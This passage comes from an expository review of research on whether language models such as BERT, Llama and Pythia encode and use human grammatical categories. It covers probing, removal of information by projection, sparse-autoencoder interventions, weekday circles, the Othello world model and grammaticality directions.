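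*Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) criticizes a second version of perturbed masking, which divides sentences into nested phrases. Wu and colleagues reported an F1 score of 42.1 for this version on the standard news test, only 2.3 points above trees that always branch to the right. Niu and colleagues found that its trees resembled right-branching trees (56.1) more than the treebank's. With random vectors in place of BERT's, the algorithm still scored 29.7. On sentences of up to ten words, it scored 51.6 with random vectors and 58.0 with BERT's, so much of the apparent structure in short sentences comes from the algorithm.

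Niu and colleagues also tested the method's underlying assumption that neighbouring words have less impact on each other when a major phrase boundary separates them. If so, impact should have a strong negative correlation with the height of the boundary in the tree, but the correlations were weak and positive.

Buder-Gröndahl replies that such criticism overlooks the method's purpose, which is to find BERT's own syntax even if it differs from a treebank's. This is a fair answer to complaints about low scores, but not to the results with random vectors or the weak correlations, which cast doubt on whether the method measures syntax. Buder-Gröndahl also argues that the dependency trees are not just chains of neighbouring words. Most of the examples in the paper run in the opposite direction from the chain baseline, and the average link across all sentences is slightly longer than in UD (3.66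 words against 3.52). But the average does not rule out a preference for neighbours, because a few very long links to the root could offset many short ones.

Other ways of extracting trees from the same 12-layer BERT give different results. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (Li and Lu, 2023) imitated linguists' tests for phrases by replacing a group of words with a placeholder, hiding its surroundings or moving it. The method assumes these changes disturb BERT's vectors less if the group is a real phrase. The resulting trees scored 49.0, against 42.1 for perturbed masking. They contained more of the treebank's noun phrases (65% against 45%) but fewer of its verb phrases (39% against 47%). The gain came partly from building linguists' ideas into the method.

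Jian and Reddy tested their attention-based trees on subjects separated from their verbs by other words. The trees recovered 79.5% of the links between subject and verb, while an earlier method without a treebank recovered 8.9%. The trees a method produces can therefore lack long-distance structure that is present in BERT.

These results support a narrower conclusion than Buder-Gröndahl's. The pattern of impacts in BERT matches neither UD nor SUD, but whether BERT's grammar is foreign to human grammar remains open. Buder-Gröndahl acknowledges that the study covers only one model, one method and one English dataset, and calls for comparisons across languages in particular.

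### Newer models

Perturbed masking does not transfer easily to most current language models, because they predict each word from the words before it and cannot use the words after a gap to guess what is missing. Li and Lu ran the phrase version on a larger BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa, a similar model, and got scores of 41.3 to 42.9, but all of these models date from 2018 or 2019. More recent research often uses treebanks again. For example, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits structural probes to dependency trees derived from the Penn Treebank.

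In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) instead studied newer models through their answers. They told ChatGPT that someone says "she had" for "She had an idea", and asked what that person would say for "We put some orders together". The example doesn't determine the rule, so the model could delete any string of words. Both ChatGPT and human participants deleted complete phrases far more often than chance. On one set of matched sentences, ChatGPT did so in 87% of English tests and 43% of Chinese ones, compared with 93% and 97% for people. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results in a test with many types of phrase.

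Liu and colleagues collected enough deletions to build a tree for a sentence by pairing it with many different examples. If a model often deletes "the cat" and "found the cat" from "John found the cat", but rarely "John found", the best tree groups the verb with its object. Trees built this way accounted for about 80% of ChatGPT's deletions and resembled the treebank's trees more than expected by chance. The treebank still had some influence, because the words deleted in every example were a phrase from the treebank.

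This is evidence against the idea that human grammar is generally a poor analogy for language models, at least for phrases. It cannot settle disputes like the one between UD and SUD, because the trees show which words belong together without marking any of them as the head.

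## Do models use grammatical categories when they predict text?

A category that a probe can decode from a model, or an extracted tree that matches a treebank, may have no effect on which word the model predicts. A model may also rely on a distinction that it stores in a form a probe decodes poorly. To find out whether a model uses a category, researchers remove or change the information and measure the effect on the model's output. They can also check whether models with high probe scores do better on tests of grammar.

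### Properties that training did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained small pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One version of the task used only sentences with a main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. Another version had only singular subjects, and a third had only singular objects. The table gives the range of probe accuracy over four networks. Guessing would score 50%.

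| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Constant, with word vectors learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4–82.9% | 78.4–82.8% | 61.4–63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 76.6–81.5% | 75.7–79.5% | 67.0–70.6% |
| Number of the object | 72.7–76.1% | 72.4–75.5% | 62.0–64.3% |

Keeping a property constant made almost no difference to the probe results. The networks in the first two columns started from pretrained word vectors, which already contained much of the information about tense and number, and training did not remove it. Networks that learned word vectors from scratch encoded less of this information, but they also encoded about as much when the property was constant as when it varied.

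The separation was not perfect, because the rules for selecting sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 88% to 89% of the time. A test with artificial strings avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and half of the strings, chosen at random, also contained a *c*. A probe could detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Probes detected it less accurately in networks with smaller vectors, so spare capacity may be one reason that networks retain irrelevant information.

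### Removing a category

In Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, the reasoning is that if a model uses a property, removing it should make the model's predictions worse. The researchers removed properties from BERT's vectors in three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Flatten the vectors along the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on the flattened vectors, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

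For a probe that relies on a single direction θ, the second step replaces each vector h with

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta \cdot h}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

In the earlier example of four word groups at the corners of a rectangle, "dog" is at (0, 0), "dogs" at (0, 1), "barks" at (3, 0) and "bark" at (3, 1). A probe for nouns and verbs relies on the direction (1, 0), and removing that direction sets the first number to zero. "Dog" and "barks" then have the same vector, as do "dogs" and "bark", so no probe can tell nouns from verbs. The second number, which separates singular from plural, is unchanged.

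Any damage to a vector can make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows their results for the last layer of the 12-layer BERT. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and with intact vectors it got 94% of them right.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
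|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (41) | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags (45) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags (12) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start of a phrase more accurately than dependency labels, yet removing information about phrase starts from the last layer did not harm the model's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. However, a model might use phrase boundaries in other layers. Removing them from BERT's middle layers did reduce its accuracy at predicting hidden words.

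The drop from 94% to 7% is much weaker evidence that BERT uses dependency labels than it seems. The procedure removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When words were hidden, both kinds of removal lowered BERT's accuracy from 57% to 4.7%. The result for coarse part-of-speech tags was clearer, with accuracy on hidden words falling to 33% when the tags were removed, compared with 55% for random directions.

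Most of that loss came from function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". In another test, Elazar and colleagues removed only the distinction between one class and all the others. This lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for determiners and 1.2 points for nouns, while random removal lowered it by up to 0.9. BERT's last layer therefore seems to use the distinction between function words and content words, but there is little evidence that it uses the distinction between nouns and other words.

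### More precise removal

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these tests and added two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the line from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of words with that label. LEACE is a related method that provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the labels. The table gives word prediction accuracy after each kind of removal, with the random control in brackets.

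| Labels removed | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the original method, random removal now did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine tags, so those two tests gave no evidence that BERT uses this information. The newer methods removed at most 45 directions, and the matching random controls had almost no effect, so these methods give better evidence that BERT's predictions depend on information related to all three sets of labels. The effects were also much smaller, with a loss of 7 to 15 points for dependency labels instead of 85.

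### One label, two encodings

Many kinds of information can help a model predict a word, so general word prediction is a broad test. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used a task that cannot be solved without information about grammatical number. BERT had to complete sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ... to the movies" with "goes" instead of "go", because the verb must agree with "boy".

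BERT used separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs, although UD's plural label covers both "boys" and "go". Lasri and colleagues trained linear probes separately on nouns and on verbs, and the probes relied on different directions, which were nearly at right angles in the later layers. They then removed each set of directions. Removing the noun directions from the subject made agreement worse, but removing the verb directions from it did not. At the position of the hidden verb, only the verb directions mattered. A single probe could still predict number for nouns and verbs together almost perfectly, so its accuracy did not reveal the two encodings.

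In the same tests, removing number from the subject reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, and removing it from the verb position reduced accuracy only from about layer 9, so BERT must have copied the information from one word to the other before then. When the researchers blocked the verb position from drawing directly on the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. Blocking every word from drawing on the subject lowered it by up to 40 points, which means that much of the information travels through other words. A tree with a single link from subject to verb therefore describes the grammatical relation correctly but not the route that the information takes in BERT.

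### Probe scores and grammar tests

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with better probe scores also have better grammar. They tested 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For example, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" should get a higher probability than the same sentence with "donates".

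For each model, Agarwal and colleagues trained structural probes and two other kinds of syntax probe on UD trees. They applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences and fitted a straight line across the models:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon$$

Here x is a model's average attachment score, y is its accuracy on BLiMP and ε is the error. For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.133, so we would expect a model with an attachment score 10 points higher to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the line explained about 5% of the variation between models. For a probe that picked each word's head, the slope was zero.

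The relationship was significant in only one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the words they refer to. Even this may be accidental, because a control probe for similarity of meaning between words, which had nothing to do with trees, also predicted success on a BLiMP test of irregular word forms.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the structural probe with the model on individual sentences. In four difficult tests, they checked whether the probe found the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of the tests, most models and their probes were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases. Unrelated results would agree about as often. For example, a probe that is right 55% of the time and a model that is right 65% of the time would agree in about 52% of cases by chance.

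This is good evidence against using attachment scores to rank models by grammatical ability, but weaker evidence about whether models use the probed structure. The models' overall BLiMP scores were similar, mostly between 78% and 86%, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Every model might also rely on links between subjects and verbs, but encode them in forms that a linear probe reads better in some models than in others. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the lack of predictive power preempts the question of whether models use the probed structure, but that question concerns what happens inside each model. They acknowledge that other probes or languages might give different results. Another annotation scheme might too, because they trained all their syntax probes on UD trees.

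### Switching number in newer models

Solinsky and Pakhomov changed grammatical number directly inside Pythia-70M, a model that writes text, by editing the plural features that their sparse autoencoders had found. When they removed these features from a plural subject, in prompts such as "the men in the park", the model predicted singular verbs. When they added the features to singular subjects, it predicted plural verbs. Singular features had less influence, which supports the idea that the model treats singular as the default. The researchers measured the effect over many verbs because a single pair such as "has" and "have" would mix number with tense.

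Some of the features that were active on plural nouns had no effect on the verb. Those features would help a probe find plurals without contributing to agreement, though they might affect other choices, such as "these" instead of "this". Another feature influenced the verb only when other words separated the subject from the verb, a situation for which no grammar of English has a separate plural.

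Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found the relevant direction without training a probe on number labels. The starting point was the model's own preference between verb forms,

$$f = (\ell_{\text{are}} + \ell_{\text{were}}) - (\ell_{\text{is}} + \ell_{\text{was}})$$

where each ℓ is the score that the model gives to a word before converting scores to probabilities. Schiffman searched for directions along which the vectors differed between prompts and along which a small change would alter f. In six models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, one direction in the later layers stood out.

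Schiffman measured agreement as the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher f than a singular one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Keeping only this direction left agreement at 0.91 or higher in every model. Removing it reduced agreement to 0.25 or lower, and reversing it reduced agreement to 0.10 or lower. After the reversal, one model's probability of "is" following "The key next to the cabinets" fell from 51% to 1%, and its probability of "are" rose from 6% to 75%. When Schiffman changed the direction throughout a longer text, GPT-2 Medium wrote "all men is created equal". Llama-3.1-8B wrote that artificial intelligence "have" made great strides, although "have" was not among the four verb forms in f.

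This is much stronger evidence that a model uses a grammatical category than the BERT studies provide, because one small change reversed a specific choice and left the text mostly coherent. Chen and Chin's swap of "think" for "expect" changed distances that a probe measured, but did not test which words the model would produce. However, removing Schiffman's direction pushed agreement accuracy well below chance. Erasing the information about number would only have reduced it to chance, so something else in the vectors must have favoured the wrong verb.

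### Features shared across languages

Brinkmann and colleagues intervened on the grammatical features that they had found to be shared by several languages. They first removed features from the input to their probes for properties such as number, gender and tense. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the probes for Llama-3-8B to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore depended mainly on a small set of features common to many languages, but this doesn't yet show that the model depends on them.

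The second test addressed that question more directly. The models translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while Brinkmann and colleagues forced one feature to an unusually high or low value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely changed other grammatical properties. But for some properties, one feature was often not enough. The values usually had to lie outside the range that occurs in normal text, and sometimes the output became nonsense. They also noticed features that strongly affected a probe but had less effect on the model's own output.

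These results show that a feature can influence the same grammatical choice in several languages. Human categories still shaped the test, because the researchers chose the most readable features by hand and counted a test as successful when a UD-trained probe changed its answer about the translation. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, a 2026 study of subject–verb agreement, avoids such probes. It replaces the output of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, one at a time and then compares which heads matter in each language.

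### Does an intervention escape the labels?

An intervention can show that a model uses the information in a direction, but the researcher still has to decide what to call that information. In amnesic probing, the annotation scheme also determines which directions to remove. Removing BERT's part-of-speech information with mean projection lowered prediction accuracy by 7 points for the 12 coarse tags and 29 points for the 45 fine ones. The larger loss makes sense because fine tags in the style of the Penn Treebank distinguish forms such as "dog" and "dogs". How much BERT uses part of speech therefore depends on the choice of tags.

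Harding's warning that an intervention can damage other information applies to correlated properties such as subjects and agents. Suppose a word's vector has two numbers, the first 1 for subjects and −1 for other words, the second 1 for agents and −1 for other words. Half the words are subjects, half are agents, and the two numbers match for 90% of words. The average vector is then (1, 0.8) for subjects and (−1, −0.8) for the rest. Mean projection removes the direction between these averages, which has this effect:

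| Word | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and agent | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (0.10, −0.12) |
| Subject but not agent | (1, −1) | (0.88, −1.10) |
| Agent but not subject | (−1, 1) | (−0.88, 1.10) |

The researcher meant to remove only information about subjects, but the second number has shrunk from 1 to 0.12 for nine words in ten. A model that used only information about agents could therefore seem to use information about subjects. Random directions cannot reveal this mistake, because they have no special connection with either property.

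Elazar and colleagues included a second control partly for this reason. After removing a property, they gave the model the correct labels and retrained its output layer. If performance recovered, the loss of the labeled property was enough to explain the earlier drop. With the newer removal methods, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three sets of labels, slightly above its original level. Part of this recovery comes from the retraining and the extra information. In the example, the retrained model could also use the subject labels in place of agent labels and be right 90% of the time. Elazar and colleagues describe the removed information as only an approximation of the property they were interested in.

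Schiffman started from the model's behaviour, which reduces the role of labels but does not eliminate it. Schiffman still chose to contrast "are" and "were" with "is" and "was", and to use prompts with singular and plural subjects. The resulting direction could represent the number of the subject or just the form of the verb. The two differ in sentences such as "You are proud of yourself", where the verb has the same form as in the plural but "yourself" is singular. If reversing the direction changed "are" without affecting the choice between "yourself" and "yourselves", verb form would be the better description.

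Researchers can also use interventions to correct their labels. Lasri and colleagues began with a single category of number and ended with two. Researchers could test in the same way whether a model separates the link between "Mary" and "has" from the link between "Mary" and "pushed", by removing each link in turn with the same number of directions.

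## Should we expect a model's features to match human grammar?

BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, which is one mismatch between a model's features and the categories of a grammar. Mismatches can take several other forms, and a probe trained on human labels would miss most of them.

| Kind of mismatch | Example | Likely result of probing with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| A finer or coarser division | BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs, while UD has one plural label | A high score that hides the difference |
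| A division that cuts across human ones | One of BERT's clusters combines countries with the related adjectives | A high score, if the vectors also separate nouns from adjectives |
| A distributed feature | Several models place the days of the week on a circle | A high score that does not reveal the circle |
| A differently framed concept | A network trained on the game Othello tracks "my" and "your" discs instead of black and white ones | A low score with a linear probe, a high one with a more flexible probe |
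| A concept people lack | The chess program AlphaZero follows plans that strong human players overlook | No result, because nobody has the labels |

When a model's groups are finer than human categories, describing them in human terms loses little, because a linguist can merge them under one label. Merging does not help when a group crosses the boundary between human categories, because no combination of UD tags picks out exactly the "words connected with countries".

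### Weekdays on a circle

Researchers often look for a single direction for each feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two directions. In sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they grouped directions that pointed roughly the same way and tested whether each group could break down into simpler features. A group breaks down if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or if they are never active together, like features for different breeds of dog. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by how hard they were to break down. In each, the points lay in calendar order around a circle.

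If a is the number of the day, counting Monday as 0, its ideal position on the circle is

$$\text{circle}(a) = \big(\cos(2\pi a/7),\; \sin(2\pi a/7)\big)$$

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first number, so neither number represents the day by itself. The circle suits calendar arithmetic because moving two days ahead is always a turn of about 103 degrees, even from Saturday to Monday. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the same step would sometimes mean jumping back to the start.

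To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the model's vector for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it got only 8 answers right, about as many as by guessing.

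They also found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's vector slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little support for this. When they moved a vector around the circle in Llama-3.1-8B in equal steps, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Clock times shifted the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to the clock times. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the vector partway to the next day had almost no effect on the predicted hour. In web text, the weekday vectors formed seven clusters with little between them.

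The model therefore seems to represent the same seven days that people do, in their usual order. A distributed feature can be hard to find and still correspond to an ordinary human category. A linear probe with seven labels could identify every day correctly, since a straight line can separate each point on the circle from the other six, but its score would not reveal that the days are arranged in a circle.

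### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs it traps in a row. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves such as "A4". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

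Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best linear probe was right for 79.6% of squares, and their best probe with a hidden layer was right for 98.3%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network again and found that the labels were the problem. The best linear probe scored 75.0% with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", but a linear probe scored 99.6% with "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. The new labels suit the task, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, because a player can work out the legal moves without knowing which colour is which.

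The "mine/yours" and "black/white" labels contain the same information, given whose turn it is. Suppose the network stores two numbers for a disc. The first is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the second is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Black discs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies opposite corners of a square, so a linear probe cannot separate them, as with words ending in -s in the earlier rectangle example. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two numbers to recover the colour.

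Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses the new framing. They pushed its vectors in the direction for "mine" or "yours" to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The board did not explain everything, however, because late in the game the network's predictions were often right at an earlier layer than the first one where the probe could recover the whole board.

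UD and SUD are related much like the two sets of Othello labels, since fixed rules convert one into the other, yet one may still be much easier to read with a linear probe. The gap was about 25 points in Othello but only 4 between UD and SUD for BERT, which could mean that neither scheme is badly framed for BERT or that both are. Othello's rules suggested a better framing, but nobody has a rulebook for predicting text, so a better framing for grammar would be harder to guess.

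### Chess plans that surprised grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Earlier studies had found familiar human concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead searched for concepts that people might lack. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's vectors that accounted for a sequence of moves. They kept a direction only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system could learn something useful from it.

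They then selected chess positions that illustrated these concepts and gave them to four leading grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters found its preferred moves more often. In one position, most players would continue an attack on one side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen so it can regroup on the other side. Schut and colleagues describe this as the only plan that keeps the advantage.

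The experiment compared only four players before and after, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It is also debatable how foreign the concepts are. Many of them combine familiar ideas in ways that break traditional principles of play, and Schut and colleagues count new connections between old concepts as new knowledge. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a network can have useful concepts that people lack but can learn.

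The comparison with language has an important limit because AlphaZero learned without human games and could discover better moves than people play. A language model learns from human text, and there is no equivalent of winning by using a better English grammar than its speakers use.

### Reasons to expect a mismatch

Training rewards a language model for predicting text by any means. Grammar helps, but so do topic, spelling, common phrases and the habits of different kinds of writers. Nothing in training separates these influences, so a feature that mixes plural nouns with surnames ending in -s may be useful even though no linguist would propose it. Limited space can add to the mixing, because superposition allows several features to share the same directions.

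Linguists also work with different units from models. They analyse words and meaningful parts of words, while a model receives tokens, which are often arbitrary pieces of words. This probably matters most in the first layers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds almost no similarity between their initial token vectors, because they divide text into different tokens. Similarity appears in the middle layers, after the models have combined the tokens.

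Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machine concepts. They cite the structural probe, which Hewitt helped develop, as an example of searching for human-like concepts in models. Their argument about confirmation bias uses the "sentiment neuron", a unit that OpenAI researchers found and named in 2017, whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues suggest writing the machine's version as "sentiment" with a small M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

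They also tried adding such words to a model's vocabulary. They trained a new word to mean a good answer by the model's standards, then used it in prompts to see what kinds of answer the model rated highly. These words can be used in ordinary sentences, which makes them more flexible than a numbered feature in a sparse autoencoder.

Hewitt and colleagues make a good argument for naming features cautiously, but they offer little evidence about grammar. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and their main examples come from Go and chess. They also accept that a long description in existing words might explain any machine concept, so their case for new words is mostly that long descriptions are awkward to use. If "plural noun for a person" describes a feature accurately, existing grammatical vocabulary is enough, even if no grammar has a separate entry for it.

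Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that larger models will automatically come to share human concepts. They expect model and human concepts to diverge further as models surpass people, because by definition people do not yet know how to do what such models can do. This argument is more convincing for chess or protein folding than for noun phrases, which any adult speaker already handles well.

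### Reasons to expect a match

Linguists define word classes partly by distribution, meaning the positions in which a word can occur. To predict the missing word in "the ___ barks", a model has to learn which words fit between "the" and a singular verb. Training therefore directly encourages the model to group nouns together, for much the same reasons that linguists do. It does much less to encourage a particular choice of head in "has pushed", because the words and their order are the same under UD and SUD.

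If people's grammars shape what they write, a language model that predicts their writing well should pick up some of the same structure. Similarly, a network trained only on Othello moves learned to track the board, because the board determines which moves are legal. But the network represented the board in terms that suited its own task, so a language model may also represent grammatical structure differently from human grammar.

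Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, add an argument from difficulty, taken from vision research. There are many ways to sort a list of numbers, but a hard problem with many competing demands may have only a few good solutions, in which case different systems that solve it are likely to resemble each other. For example, artificial networks trained to recognize objects develop edge detectors much like those in the mammalian visual system. A system that uses language must also meet many demands at once, including storing words, processing them quickly and handling new sentences. If few systems can meet them all, brains and language models may have arrived at similar solutions.

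Whether this applies to language is still an open question. Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, objects that language divides into quite separate problems, such as sound, grammar and meaning, so each part may have several solutions even if the whole is hard. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people process these parts together more than this division suggests.

### Do different models grow alike?

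Huh and colleagues proposed a more general form of convergence in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They hypothesized that models' representations become more similar as the models improve, even when some learn from text and others from images, because the representations all approach the same statistical description of the world.

The evidence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. A local measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in two models. A global measure compares the arrangement of all the items at once. Model size and the practice of comparing many layers can both inflate similarity scores, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues reanalysed the evidence with corrections for chance. The growth in global similarity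 largely disappeared, while models still agreed increasingly on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours.

The global result is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the trend when it is applied to the highest score over many layers, so global convergence remains possible. But *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612) on one global measure, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from their shared design.

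Models that agree on which words are neighbours could share word classes even if they disagree about distances, because word classes depend on which words belong together. Structural probes depend on distances, so their results might vary more from model to model. Nobody has shown this for grammatical categories, however, since the debate is about representations in general.

Even if all models converged on the same categories, those could be categories that people do not use. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. That makes the features less likely to be an accident of one network, but Nanda and colleagues had to change the labels to show how one network encoded them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence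 for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a better account of what representations are about, the convergence hypothesis may rest on accidental correlations mistaken for shared content.

### A direction for grammaticality

Grammaticality is a category that does not belong to any particular annotation scheme. A model's probabilities are a poor guide to whether a sentence is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald note that GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence has rarer words. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model's vectors contain a better guide.

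Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made ungrammatical sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in ordinary text. They trained a linear probe to tell these from the originals, then tested it on sentences that linguists and others had judged. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than the model's probabilities did. It was worse than the probabilities at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it was not just detecting whether a sentence was odd.

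The probe also worked to some extent in languages it had not been trained on. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored a random grammatical Swedish sentence higher than a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% when sentences were scored by probability. The figures for Japanese were 70% and 59%. Probabilities did better than the probe on closely matched pairs of Dutch sentences.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages:

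$$\theta = \mu_{\text{gram}} - \mu_{\text{ungram}}$$

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · x is greater than zero, where x is the sentence's centred vector. Li and Kim computed θ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP. They counted the probe as successful on a set if it was at least 5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on shuffled labels. The success rate ranged from 13% for the smallest model to 94% for Qwen3-14B.

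In a second experiment, Li and Kim trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon, such as verb agreement, and tested them on others. Leaving out the tests on the phenomenon used in training lowered the success rate by only about 2 percentage points. They also trained probes on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn to treat unlikely sentences as grammatical. Average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model.

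The separation from other kinds of oddness was less complete. Probes for grammaticality succeeded on 11% of tests of properties such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of tests of grammar. When Li and Kim removed the directions for these other properties, the probes worked about as well as before, but removing the average direction from other grammatical tests made them fail.

These results are good evidence that larger models separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that neither probability nor plausibility fully explains. But even in the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy in English. The results also do not come from interventions, so they do not show whether the models use this direction when generating text.

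It is less clear that the direction corresponds to anything in a grammar. In generative theories, a sentence is ungrammatical because the rules give it no structure, and the rules contain no category called "ungrammatical". Linguists also separate agreement errors from word-order errors, while a single direction in the model covers both. The direction may be a general signal of error, which would make it coarser than any distinction in a grammar. Li and Kim have not yet connected it to the models' representations of sentence structure. UD and SUD describe the same grammatical sentences, so the direction gives no reason to prefer either.

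### Are language models relevant to linguistics at all?

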